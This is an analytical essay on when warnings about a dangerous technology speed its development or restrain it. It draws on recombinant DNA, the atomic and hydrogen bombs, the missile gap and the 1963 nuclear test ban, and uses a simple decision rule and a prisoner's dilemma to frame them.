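# When warnings about a technology speed its development and when they restrain it

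## What counts as a warning, and how its effect can be judged

People who expect a new technology to do great harm usually try to warn somebody who can stop it. Governments have reacted in opposite ways. In 1939 physicists told President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb, and the United States built one first. In 1974 chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons, then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer, and thirteen years later governments signed a treaty to cut production. Since 2023 researchers and company heads have been warning about advanced artificial intelligence, and nobody yet knows whether their warnings will speed its development or restrain it.

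Genetics produced both reactions within a few years. In the early 1970s biologists were learning to join DNA from one organism to the DNA of another, a technique called recombinant DNA. In the United States, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to put off two types of experiment until somebody had evaluated the risks. Soviet leaders had already decided to set up a very large secret programme that would use the new genetics to make bacteria and viruses better suited to war. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, dates that decision to 1969–1971. Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, reports that some members of the Soviet delegation to the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists met to agree on safety rules, took part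 in the weapons programme.

The Americans and the Soviet leaders were not reacting to the same claim. Berg and colleagues feared that *E. coli*, a bacterium that commonly lives in the human gut, might carry new genes out of a laboratory and spread them, whoever owned the laboratory. In Moscow the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov, a scientific adviser to the Politburo, probably argued that the American military would use genetic engineering to make deadly new germs. (That is Zilinskas's inference; Ovchinnikov's own memorandum has never come to light.)

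### Warnings and outcomes

A warning about a hazard is a claim that a technology will harm people or the environment whoever owns it. A warning about a rival is a claim that an adversary is building the technology or will build it first. One speaker can make both claims in the same letter. Either claim can be false and still count as a warning. For example, after President Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme in November 1969, the KGB kept telling scientists in the Soviet weapons laboratories that the United States was still doing the work.

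To count as a warning, a claim must also be made by one person to another. In *How to warn*, an article on forecasts of war and mass atrocity, Meyer and Otto (2016) distinguish warnings from signs and indications. A worrying laboratory result is only a sign until someone explains what it means to a person with power. Meyer, De Franco and Otto go further and treat warning as an attempt at persuasion. Officials accept some warnings, but they ignore or disbelieve others, or believe them and still do nothing. A warning can therefore be correct and famous without having had any effect.

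Acceleration means that a warning leads people to put more money or staff into developing the technology, or to develop it faster. Restraint means a pause, limit, ban or abandonment adopted because of the warning, voluntarily or by law. Matthijs Maas, who studies the governance of AI, defines restraint more narrowly in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), as a decision to withhold a technology indefinitely. The American pause of 1974 would hardly meet his definition, since the scientists who called it meant to resume.

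Many outcomes are mixed. One country stops while another speeds up, or a government limits one use of a technology and spends more on another. It makes sense to score each actor and activity separately rather than average them into a single verdict. In biotechnology, for example, American university laboratories count as restraint and the Soviet military as acceleration.

A warning about a hazard can also speed a technology's development, because a description of how much damage something could do is useful to anyone who wants to do damage. At Asilomar, the biologist David Baltimore called recombinant DNA possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare, and in the same remarks ruled the subject out of discussion (Cobb, 2025, *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*). There is no sign that his remark helped anyone develop weapons, and the Soviet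 biological weapons programme was already running.

### Predictors that somebody could have scored in advance

Three features of a technology are the main candidates for predicting whether a warning will speed its development or restrain it: military relevance, unilateral feasibility and commercial stakes. A predictor is useful only if an observer could have scored it on the day the warning arrived. Otherwise, someone could easily infer that a weapon mattered to a state's generals because the state built it, and then conclude that military relevance predicts building.

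Military relevance is how much the armed forces of the time believed the technology would add to what they already had, even if that belief later proved wrong. The evidence for it lies in doctrine, test programmes and budgets from before the warning. The score also needs a date, because the belief can change. According to Zilinskas, most of the highest officials in the Soviet defence ministry came to think during the 1960s that nuclear weapons were far superior to chemical and biological ones, and the germ programme lost support. Soviet biological weapons would therefore have scored fairly low in 1968. A few years later the promise of genetic engineering had changed the generals' view, and Ovchinnikov's warning had contributed to the change. When a warning has itself changed the perceived military relevance of a technology, only a score from before the warning gives a fair test of whether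 relevance predicts the warning's effect.

Unilateral feasibility is whether one actor would gain, or at least not lose, by holding back while others continue. The score depends on what planners expected to happen to their own country if it stopped and its rival carried on.

The word "unilateral" can be confusing because people also use it for one actor's power to defeat everyone else's restraint by building the technology. "Unilateral feasibility" refers only to whether an actor can bear the consequences of its own restraint. A state with a large nuclear arsenal may be able to give up germ weapons without weakening its security, but another state that keeps breeding plague can still expose the whole world to an epidemic. When both are true of a technology, each country can give it up with little loss, yet any one of them can undo the restraint of the rest. Maas uses "unilateral" in a third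 sense, contrasting it with "coordinated" to separate restraint an actor chose alone from restraint it chose as part of an agreement.

Commercial stakes are the profits that firms expect to gain or lose from a limit, including profits on substitutes. A firm that sells the replacement for a banned product may welcome the ban. A technology's value to society is a poor guide to these stakes, as the research group AI Impacts says of its own examples in *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* It puts the possible benefit of cooling the planet by geoengineering at $1–10 trillion a year, for a cost of $1–10 billion. Nobody has gone ahead, but this is weak evidence of restraint if nobody could have collected much of the benefit. Faster Covid vaccines would have saved many lives, but it is unclear how much of that value Pfizer or Moderna could have turned into revenue. AI Impacts considers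 this uncertainty the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show people resisting strong temptations.

Two other possible factors, framing and timing, concern the warning more than the technology. One form of framing is securitization, which means presenting an issue as a threat to survival that justifies exceptional measures. Timing may matter because of entrenchment, the build-up of investment, users, skills and interests that makes a technology hard to change. The Collingridge dilemma, named after the British scholar David Collingridge, is that a technology is easy to change only early on, before its harms are known.

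### A rule for holding back

The following rule is an illustration. No government worked it out on paper, and nobody could measure the terms with any precision. An actor holds back when

H > B + p × L

where H is the harm it avoids by its own restraint, B is the benefit it forgoes, p is the probability that a rival builds, and L is the loss if only the rival has the technology. Military relevance shows up mostly in L and partly in B. Commercial stakes belong in B.

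With the invented values H = 10, B = 4, L = 5 and p = 0.4, the right-hand side is 4 + 0.4 × 5 = 6, which is less than 10, so the actor holds back. It would hold back even if it were certain that the rival would build (p = 1), because 4 + 5 = 9 is still less than 10. Unilateral feasibility means that the actor would hold back even at p = 1, as it does here.

Now suppose the technology gives its owner a large military advantage. H stays at 10 and p at 0.4, but B rises to 12 and L to 30. The right-hand side is 12 + 0.4 × 30 = 24, so the actor builds. A rival facing the same numbers builds too, and they are in a race.

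To see why they may regret it, suppose each programme does 10 units of harm to its owner and 10 to the other side, for example through fallout or an escaped germ. The actor cannot avoid the harm from its rival's programme by restraining itself, so H excludes that harm, but the actor's final result includes it. The table gives that result in each case, with mutual restraint set at zero.

| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
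|---|---|---|
| **Actor holds back** | 0 | −30 − 10 = −40 |
| **Actor builds** | 12 − 10 = +2 | 12 − 10 − 10 = −8 |

Building gives the actor 2 instead of 0 if the rival holds back, and −8 instead of −40 if the rival builds. Building is better either way, and the rival faces the same payoffs, so both build and end up at −8 when they could both have had 0. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to hold back does not solve it, because each side gains 2 by cheating while the other keeps its word. The parties also need a penalty for cheating and verification, which means checking that each side is keeping the agreement.

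Some races have a different structure. If B returns to 4 and L stays at 30, neither side wants the technology for its own sake, because building alone yields 4 − 10 = −6. Each would build only out of fear of the other. The actor holds back as long as it thinks p is below 0.2. At p = 0.1, for example, the right-hand side is 7, which is less than H, so the actor holds back. If a warning about a rival then raises the estimate to 0.4, the right-hand side rises to 16 and the actor builds. A warning about a hazard raises the left-hand side instead. If it raised H from 10 to 17, the actor would hold back again.

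The rule treats p as independent of what the actor does, but a rival often builds because it has seen the actor building. The rule also counts only the harm that the actor cares about, and a government may care little about harm to foreigners or to future generations of its own citizens.

In the prisoner's dilemma version, the actor builds even at p = 0, because 12 is more than 10. A warning about a rival therefore doesn't change the decision. Someone studying the history who knew only that an alarm came before a crash programme would blame the alarm for a programme that would have happened anyway.

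### Evidence that the warning made the difference

Calling a warning a cause means claiming that events would have gone differently without it. Political scientists routinely reason this way, imagining a case with the supposed cause removed, although Fearon (1991), in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science*, found the method's standing unclear. Historians cannot rerun 1939, but they can look for evidence that would be surprising if the warning had not mattered.

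Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, sorts such evidence by how strongly it supports or undermines an explanation. Failing a "hoop test" rules an explanation out, but passing does not confirm it. Finding a "smoking gun" confirms an explanation, while not finding one weakens it only somewhat. A "straw in the wind" makes an explanation slightly more or less likely. A "doubly decisive" test, which is very rare, confirms one explanation and eliminates the others. Collier adds that these categories are not rigid, and that the same document can be a straw in the wind to one researcher and a smoking gun to another who knows the background better.

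A warning can have influenced a decision only if it reached the decision-makers before they decided, though early timing alone doesn't prove influence. Records of the decision can provide strong evidence, ideally a private minute from the time in which officials give the warning as their reason. A speech or a memoir is weaker evidence, since politicians like to cite an alarm in support of what they already wanted to do. Plans from before the warning are therefore important evidence. If a budget was already climbing, the warning can account only for growth beyond the existing trend. If officials had planned nothing, or the opposite, and reversed themselves within months, the case that the warning influenced them is strong.

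The American pause meets these criteria well. Several groups were planning the experiments when the 1974 letter appeared, and the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium as "universally observed".

The Soviet decision is much harder to judge. Vladimir Pasechnik, the first defector from the programme, placed Ovchinnikov's memorandum in 1970 or early 1971. If the leadership decided in 1969, at the early end of Zilinskas's range, the memorandum came too late to be the cause. Pasechnik had also never read it and knew its contents from friends. The Soviet documents of the time remain classified, so the lack of direct evidence that the memorandum influenced the decision counts for very little. Another explanation is that Ovchinnikov wanted money for a backward Soviet biology and knew that weapons would bring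 it in. In a 2019 addendum, Collier accepts the political scientist Sherry Zaks's point that rival explanations need not exclude each other, so Ovchinnikov may have raised the alarm to get funds and the generals may have sincerely believed him.

When a state abandons a promising technology, people tend to conclude afterwards that it would never have worked, because otherwise the state would have raced to build it. Maas thinks this mistake is common, and that unbuilt technologies also go unrecorded, which biases any list of cases. Avoiding the mistake requires finding out what the planners believed about feasibility and cost before they stopped. Sometimes they stopped for several reasons. According to the Verfassungsblog account, nuclear-powered aircraft were abandoned because of expense as well as worries about risk, so whoever warned about the risk deserves only part of the credit.

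## The atomic bomb, the hydrogen bomb and the missile gap

Three times between 1939 and 1961, American officials heard that a rival was ahead in nuclear weapons or soon would be, and each time they built faster. With the atomic bomb and the missile gap, the rival turned out to have much less than they feared. With the hydrogen bomb, the government's own scientific advisers also warned against the weapon itself, so President Truman had to weigh its dangers against the risk of falling behind the Soviet Union.

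### The German bomb, 1939–1945

German chemists discovered in December 1938 that uranium atoms can split, and within months physicists in several countries saw that this might make a bomb possible. One of them, Joseph Rotblat, was living in Poland and tried to put the idea out of his mind. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, he says he decided to work on a bomb only after Germany had overrun his country. He thought that if Hitler had the bomb, only the threat of retaliation could stop him from using it, so he wanted to build one to prevent either side from using it.

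Refugee scientists brought the same fear to the U.S. government. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt that the physicist Leo Szilard had largely drafted, and Roosevelt set up a small committee on uranium. Spending stayed low until 1941, when a British committee concluded that a bomb was feasible and could be ready in time to affect the war. The Manhattan Project, the industrial effort to build the bomb, began in 1942.

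The project's backers thought that a few bombs might decide the war, and that the Allies could lose if they held back while Hitler went ahead. They also could not check what Germany was doing. Preston (2017) describes Allied analysts piecing together fragments from many sources, and concludes that uncertainty and fear of the worst case drove the Allies to build first.

The German effort had stalled early. By the end of 1942, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*, the Germans had decided that a bomb was unlikely to succeed, and they never turned their research into an industrial programme. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, sent a team called the Alsos Mission into Europe to find out how far they had got. Its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, found the answer in documents at Strasbourg in November 1944, eight months before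 the first American test. Goudsmit recalled, in the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*, that the documents proved beyond dispute that Germany had no atomic weapons.

If fear of Germany had been the only reason for the project, it should have ended there. But the war with Japan continued, and some officials were already thinking about the Soviet Union. In *Rotblat Account*, Rotblat recalls Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. According to the Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the Interim Committee, which advised the government on atomic policy, concluded in May 1945 that the United States should try to keep its nuclear superiority in case international relations deteriorated.

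Rotblat resigned and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. Colleagues who stayed most often told him they were curious whether the calculations would prove right. Others expected the bomb to save American lives in the war with Japan, or feared for their careers. He thought most of his colleagues were content to let somebody else decide how to use their work.

Rotblat's departure is complicated evidence because he may not have left entirely by choice. Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, reports the biographer Andrew Brown's argument that the British partly pushed him out. According to Brown, they were quarrelling with Groves over French scientists and wanted to simplify matters by removing non-British members from their delegation, including Rotblat, who was still a Polish citizen. In a comment on the same post, Groves's biographer Stan Norris adds that Groves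 tried to limit who heard the news about Germany, to keep the scientists working. Many of them may not have known that the original reason for the project had gone, so the lack of other resignations is weak evidence that they had stopped caring about it.

Scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory did try to influence what happened next. In *The Franck Report* of 11 June 1945, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) wrote that fear of Germany had been the main motive for American scientists, and warned of a nuclear arms race. They argued that secrecy would protect the United States for a few years at most, because physicists elsewhere already knew the basic facts. Other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start and eight to ten to draw level. The United States would then be more exposed than countries that were more spread out, because its people and industry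 were packed into a few large cities.

Franck and colleagues wanted the government to demonstrate the bomb to representatives of the United Nations, in a desert or on a barren island, and then seek an agreement with "actual and efficient controls". These could mean rationing uranium ore or tracking every pound mined. They never asked the government to stop working on the bomb. If no agreement was possible, they advised the United States to keep the bomb hidden to delay the race and widen its lead, provided that the government kept funding the work.

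By the time the Franck Report arrived, the Interim Committee had already decided, on 1 June, to recommend using the bomb on Japan without warning. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), James Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June, where an aide falsely told him that the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, was out of town. Nobody knows whether Stimson ever read it. On 16 June the committee's scientific panel advised that it could think of no demonstration likely to end the war (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*, 1945). The Franck Report is poor evidence about how leaders weigh a hazard against a military advantage, because the leaders may never have seen it.

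After the war the United States proposed international control. The State Department's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946) distinguished "safe" from "dangerous" activities and recommended an international Atomic Development Authority. The authority would run dangerous activities such as uranium mining itself, so that inspectors would not have to police rival national programmes. The financier Bernard Baruch took a tougher version to the United Nations in June 1946, with penalties that no great power could veto. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to give up their bombs first, and the Americans wanted to keep them until the controls were working, so each asked the other to bear the risk of the transition. Carl Robichaud, a specialist in nuclear policy, argues in Asterisk that the talks failed partly because neither Truman nor Stalin saw the bomb primarily as a common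 threat. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate who opposed Baruch, wrote decades later that Stalin would never have given up building his own bomb and knew that Truman would not give up his.

### The hydrogen bomb, 1949–1950

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. The historian Vince Houghton notes that American experts had thought 1953 the earliest probable date. The Chicago scientists' guess, made in 1945, was much closer.

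Truman announced the Soviet test on 23 September. The Atomic Energy Commission ran the weapons programme, and one of its five members, Lewis Strauss, then wrote to the other four about a much larger bomb known as the "Super". American scientists had been discussing it since the war. An atomic bomb would ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen whose atoms release enormous energy when they fuse. The commission asked its scientific advisers whether to begin an all-out effort to develop the Super.

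The General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, met on 29 and 30 October with eight of its nine members present. None of the eight would endorse a high-priority programme to build the hydrogen bomb, then called the Super. They did not oppose nuclear weapons in general, and in the same report they urged the Atomic Energy Commission to study ways of producing more fissile material and to work harder on atomic bombs for tactical use. They gave the Super a better than even chance of success within five years, though only a full test could show that a design worked. Once designers had solved ignition, they could make the explosion as large as they liked by adding more deuterium, which was cheap.

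Six of them, including Oppenheimer, wanted the United States to promise unconditionally not to build it. They argued that using such a bomb would mean deciding to slaughter a vast number of civilians, and that the radioactivity from a few large ones might harm the whole world. They also thought the military case was weak. The Soviets might not have a Super within ten years, and an American programme would not deter them from trying. If the Soviets did use one, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its stock of atomic bombs. The six also thought the country could set an example of limits on war by renouncing the weapon.

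People later disputed how complete a renunciation the six had wanted. At the 1954 hearings on his security clearance, Oppenheimer at first denied that their opposition had been unqualified and permanent. He then conceded under questioning, Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* reports, that they had opposed the programme itself and not just a crash effort. They had written that "a super bomb should never be produced".

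The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called the Super "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but their proposal was more conditional. They proposed that Truman say it was wrong to start developing the weapon and invite other countries to join a pledge not to build one. They thought the pledge could work even without inspectors, because a country would have to test the weapon and others could very probably detect the test. If anyone cheated, the United States could retaliate with atomic bombs. The proposal therefore included verification and a penalty, which a bare promise lacks in a prisoner's dilemma.

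But a test would reveal the cheating only after the cheater had a working device. The five commissioners estimated that development would take at least three years, so the United States might have faced a Soviet Super for that long without one of its own. Whether to accept the pledge depended on how dangerous those years would be.

The commissioners were also divided. In *Development of a “Super” Bomb*, a memorandum to Truman, the commission's chairman, Lilienthal (1949), reported that three of them opposed building the Super at that time. The other two, Strauss and Gordon Dean, wanted to approach Moscow secretly about controls first, and to build the bomb if that failed and the Defense Department agreed. All five accepted that the Soviets could probably develop the weapon about as quickly as the Americans, and that by 1956 Supers might add little to the area that the United States could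 destroy with atomic bombs. Lilienthal concluded that the Super would not make the country stronger. Henry Smyth pointed out that a refusal would be easier to reverse than an all-out programme. Dean thought that announcing a refusal would grant Moscow a potential monopoly.

The military leadership had no such doubts. On 23 November the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) told the defence secretary that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the hydrogen bomb if the United States did not, and that American restraint would not stop anyone else from developing it. They thought these points decisively outweighed the moral objections.

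Two days later Strauss gave Truman a fuller argument in *Letter to President Harry S Truman* (1949). He wrote that a "government of atheists" would not hold back on moral grounds and might have started years earlier. The Kremlin would not believe an American renunciation, he argued, and reversing it during a crisis might look like a hostile act. He added that the Super, unlike the atomic bomb, could be useful against an army spread over a wide area. The commissioners had told Truman that perhaps ten Supers might dangerously pollute the atmosphere, but Strauss wrote that newer studies put the number at many hundreds.

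Under the rule that an actor holds back when H > B + p × L, the two sides disagreed mainly over L, the loss if only the rival has the weapon. The six advisers thought that atomic bombs kept L small, so they would have held back even if they were sure that the Soviets would build the Super. The Joint Chiefs thought L so large that even a modest chance of a Soviet Super justified an American one. Both sides also cited the Super's power. The advisers feared it because its power had no limit, while the Joint Chiefs wanted it as the most powerful offensive weapon known.

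On 31 January 1950 Truman decided to go ahead, but he did not order the crash programme that Strauss had asked for. In a letter to Lilienthal, Truman (1950) directed the commission to find out whether a thermonuclear weapon was feasible, and left the scale and pace of the work to the commission and the Defense Department. In his public announcement, *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (Truman Library, 1950), he said the work was needed to defend the country against "any possible aggressor" and would continue until there was a satisfactory plan for international control of atomic energy. That condition was much harder to meet than the pledge that Fermi and Rabi had proposed, which Truman never put to Moscow.

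The timing of Truman's decision is better evidence of his motives than his announcement of it. For four years after the war, the Super had been a subject of small-scale theoretical work. Developing the Super became national policy just over four months after Truman announced the Soviet test. The warning about a rival very probably caused this change, despite the advisers' warning about the hazard.

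Truman also ordered a review of American strategy, which became the National Security Council's *NSC 68*. *NSC 68* predicted that the risk of Soviet pressure or attack would be much greater if the Soviet Union got the hydrogen bomb first, and that if the United States got it first, it could put more pressure on the Soviets for a while. Yet *NSC 68* also said that the United States would be better off in the long run if countries effectively eliminated atomic weapons, so the government faced a prisoner's dilemma.

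The United States tested a thermonuclear device in November 1952. The Soviet Union followed in August 1953 with a smaller bomb that used some fusion. Its physicists had started work on the problem before the American decision. Many years later, York judged in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that Oppenheimer's committee had been basically correct. Truman had to choose without that hindsight, a few months after his experts' estimate of when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb had proved wrong by nearly four years.

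### The missile gap, 1957–1961

In August 1957 the Soviet Union successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched the satellite Sputnik. In November a panel of civilian experts gave President Eisenhower a secret study, known as the Gaither Report after the panel's first chairman. The panel had started out studying shelters against nuclear attack, but it went on to warn that by 1959 Soviet missiles might be able to destroy America's bombers on the ground. It recommended raising the planned initial force of American ICBMs from 80 to 600 and spending about $25 billion on shelters.

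Those bombers were the United States' main means of retaliation, so a Soviet lead in missiles seemed to make a surprise attack more likely. If the panel was right, holding back alone would have been very dangerous. Eisenhower had more confidence in the existing deterrent than the panel did, and he resisted much of the spending, including the shelter programme. But his officials could not simply count the Soviet missiles, because the Soviet Union was largely closed to foreigners and no agreement allowed inspectors in.

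The "missile gap" was a difference between forecasts. Bird and Bird explain in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* that officials compared the missiles the United States planned to have with those the Soviet Union might have by the same date. Forecasts of the Soviet force varied widely, and *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), a CIA memorandum, lists the figures that each part of the intelligence community had given the year before. In September 1961 the agencies issued a new joint estimate, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), from which the Air Force's intelligence chief dissented. The table compares their figures for Soviet ICBMs ready on launchers.

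| Date of forecast | Source | Mid-1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | Army and Navy | 50 | 200 |
| 1960 | CIA | 150 | 400 |
| 1960 | Air Force | 200 | 700 |
| September 1961 | Joint estimate | 10–25 (as of September) | 75–125 |
| September 1961 | Air Force dissent | about 50 | about 250 |

Even the estimate of 10 to 25 for 1961 was probably too high, since historians usually put the number of operational Soviet ICBMs at about four. The new forecast for 1963 was much more accurate. In October of that year, American analysts estimated that 105 to 120 Soviet launchers were operational.

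The earlier forecasters had assumed that Soviet leaders wanted several hundred ICBMs as soon as possible. By September 1961 the agencies believed that the Soviets had chosen around 1958 to deploy only a few of their first model and work on a better one, because the first was too cumbersome. The agencies had been roughly right about shorter-range missiles. They now counted 250 to 300 medium-range launchers, about the same as in their previous estimate, most within reach of NATO targets in Europe.

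Bird and Bird blame the mistake on several causes, including Soviet secrecy, limited intelligence and biased analysis. The Air Force, which stood to gain from a large American missile force, gave the highest estimates of Soviet missile strength, and the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest. That pattern suggests self-interest but does not prove it. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev also encouraged the error and helped spread the warning by exaggerating his country's missile strength to impress the West.

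The United States responded to the Soviet successes of 1957 by beginning or accelerating the funding of about a dozen strategic attack programmes at once, according to Bird and Bird. Two of the main weapons, the Atlas ICBM and the Polaris submarine missile, were already in development before Sputnik, so in their case only the extra speed and numbers count as acceleration.

John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960. According to Military Wiki, his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, searched satellite photographs soon after taking office, found none of the large Soviet launchers, and said in February 1961 that there was no evidence of a large-scale Soviet effort to build ICBMs. In March Kennedy still asked Congress for more money for Polaris and for Minuteman, a new ICBM that crews could launch quickly from underground silos. By the autumn of 1961 the intelligence agencies had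 concluded that the Soviet force was tiny. The Air Force put the first Minutemen on alert a year later, in October 1962, and had 1,000 by 1967.

Bird and Bird credit the September estimate with giving the government a new basis for its weapons purchases in 1962 and 1963. But correcting the alarm did not undo the build-up, much as learning that Germany had no bomb had not ended the Manhattan Project. Satellites now let the United States count Soviet launchers without Soviet permission, although the two governments were still years from agreeing to limit them.

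## Radioactive fallout and the 1963 test ban

In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons except underground. The agreement followed nine years of public alarm about fallout, the radioactive debris that a nuclear explosion scatters. This warning came in the middle of the arms race and was about a hazard, since fallout could make people ill whichever country had set off the bomb.

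### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. The planners expected a yield of 6 megatons (equal to 6 million tons of TNT) and got 15, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014). *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) gives the expected yield as 8 megatons. Because the bomb went off on an islet in a coral reef, it sucked up enormous amounts of debris and dropped much of it nearby. The Americans evacuated 236 Marshall Islanders, but left the people of Rongelap, 110 miles away, under the fallout for two days.

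Officials tried to keep the details secret, but a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, had been 14 miles outside the area the U.S. Navy had declared dangerous. The Navy had drawn that area to keep spies away, without considering health. The boat's 23 crewmen reached port contaminated on 14 March, and the story spread around the world. One of them, Aikichi Kuboyama, died in September of a liver illness that the radiation may have made worse.

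In April the Marshall Islanders petitioned the United Nations to stop the tests, and India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a "standstill agreement". Within weeks, the Joint Chiefs of Staff rejected a pause. They argued that the United States was ahead in nuclear technology and that Moscow could catch up by breaking the agreement.

### Pauling's petition and the children's teeth

The public worried most about strontium-90, a product of nuclear fission with a half-life of about 29 years. It passed from grass to cows' milk, and then into children's bones and teeth, because the body treats it much like calcium. By the late 1950s most Americans told pollsters that fallout was a "real danger", according to PeaceVoice's *Baby teeth collected six decades ago will reveal the damage*. The Atomic Energy Commission denied that the tests harmed anyone's health, although its internal studies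 had raised questions about strontium-90 in food.

The American chemist Linus Pauling took a petition against nuclear testing to the United Nations on 15 January 1958. The National Library of Medicine counts 9,235 scientists' signatures, while Ynetnews' *The scientist who tried to save the world* gives more than 11,000. Pauling wrote that each test added to the radioactive burden on every part of the world. He also argued that countries could still agree on controls while only three had nuclear weapons. President Eisenhower had already complained about scientists who seemed to be "out of their own field of competence".

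That November, Suffolk University's *Dr. Linus Pauling, November 16, 1958* (2009) reports, Pauling estimated that each year of testing would kill about 15,000 people then living. A rough calculation gives a similar number. UNSCEAR, the United Nations committee on radiation, later estimated in *Exposures to the public from man-made sources of radiation* that the world average dose from atmospheric tests peaked in 1963 at 0.11 millisieverts, roughly a twentieth of what people receive each year from natural sources. Suppose that the risk of fatal cancer is proportional to dose, at about 5% per sievert. With 3.2 billion people alive, the dose from that single year would cause

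0.00011 × 0.05 × 3.2 billion ≈ 17,600 deaths

or about one person in 180,000. The sum depends on the assumption that very small doses do proportionate harm, which scientists still debate. If they do none, the true figure could be close to zero. So Pauling and the officials who played down the danger could both cite the same doses, one side multiplying by the world's population and the other looking at the risk to a single person.

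In St. Louis, the Committee for Nuclear Information set out to measure how much strontium-90 children were absorbing. It collected baby teeth, which children lose anyway, because nobody could take bone samples from thousands of healthy children. A tooth takes up most of its strontium while it is forming, around birth and in infancy, so a tooth shed at age seven shows roughly how contaminated the family's food was seven years earlier. *Baby Tooth Survey*, the organisers' booklet, explained that collection had to start at once because the teeth then falling out were irreplaceable.

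The physician Louise Reiss recruited volunteers who held "Tooth Roundups" in schools and catalogued tens of thousands of teeth a year. Public Health Service grants in 1959 paid for a laboratory at Washington University, but it did not open until 1961, according to the Missouri Encyclopedia. Technicians there crushed the teeth and measured their radioactivity behind steel cut from an old battleship. The survey eventually collected 320,000 teeth, about 100,000 of which were never used, according to UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health's *Cold War cache of 100,000 baby teeth provides unique opportunity*.

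The Baby Tooth Survey's most famous result is that children born in St. Louis in 1963 had 50 times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as children born in 1950. That result cannot have influenced the treaty, because children born in 1963 kept their baby teeth until about 1969. Politicians in 1963 had only earlier results, for children born in the 1950s. The survey measured exposure but did not follow the children to see who fell ill.

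The physician Eric Reiss presented the tooth survey's findings to the Senate in testimony for the treaty, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Incisors in the heartland*. Alvarez and Mangano (2022) credit the survey with an important role in ratification, but Mangano's research group now owns the leftover teeth, so he is not a neutral judge. The Senate also approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19, well above the two-thirds it needed. The survey probably had more effect by keeping parents thinking about fallout than by changing senators' votes.

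### "Clean" bombs

Weapons scientists also responded to the alarm by working on bombs that made less fallout. Most fallout comes from fission, the splitting of heavy atoms. Fusion, which supplies part of a hydrogen bomb's energy, leaves much less radioactive debris, so designers tried to increase its share.

In June 1957, after meeting with Eisenhower, the physicists Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence told reporters about weapons that were 96% "pure". Brotherhood of the Bomb's *Notes for Chapter Nineteen* quotes Eisenhower predicting, about two days later, "an absolutely clean bomb" within a few years. Eisenhower offered to let foreigners watch a test with reduced fallout, and officials worked through the options in the Atomic Energy Commission's *Demonstration Shot for Operation Hardtack*, but the demonstration never took place. Aides reminded Eisenhower in a *Pre-press conference briefing*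 (1957) that Khrushchev thought it stupid to call a weapon clean when it did a dirty job.

Bombs were also clean only relative to their total yield. The largest bomb ever tested, a 50-megaton Soviet device in 1961, got 97% of its energy from fusion, but the other 3% was still 1.5 megatons of fission, about a hundred times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Burr and Montford conclude that the research on clean bombs led to no significant results. The research still counts as acceleration, because it was extra weapons work that people justified by a warning about a hazard. It also gave supporters of testing a new argument, since nobody could perfect a clean bomb without more tests.

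### The pause of 1958–1961

Eisenhower was personally interested in a halt to testing. In May 1954 he complained privately that everybody seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". But for four years he was reluctant to overrule the Atomic Energy Commission, now chaired by Lewis Strauss, who had pressed Truman to build the hydrogen bomb.

In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was stopping its tests. The same month a panel under the physicist Hans Bethe told the White House that by the end of the year the United States should be ahead in nearly all sizes of weapon. A ban that both sides kept would preserve that lead, so stopping seemed to carry little military disadvantage. Experts from both blocs then met in Geneva and reported that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton (a thousand tons of TNT) and 90% of underground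 tests down to five kilotons. The next day, 22 August, Eisenhower offered to suspend testing for a year if the other nuclear powers did too. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all hurried through some last tests before negotiations opened on 31 October.

In July 1958 Teller and Willard Libby, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, wanted nuclear testing to continue but feared that public opinion might force the government to stop it completely. In a message to the commission's new chairman, since published by the U.S. State Department, they proposed either rationing each side's fallout or allowing only underground tests. Either plan, they wrote, would remove "a most powerful objection to continued testing". The 1963 treaty took the second approach, allowing only underground tests.

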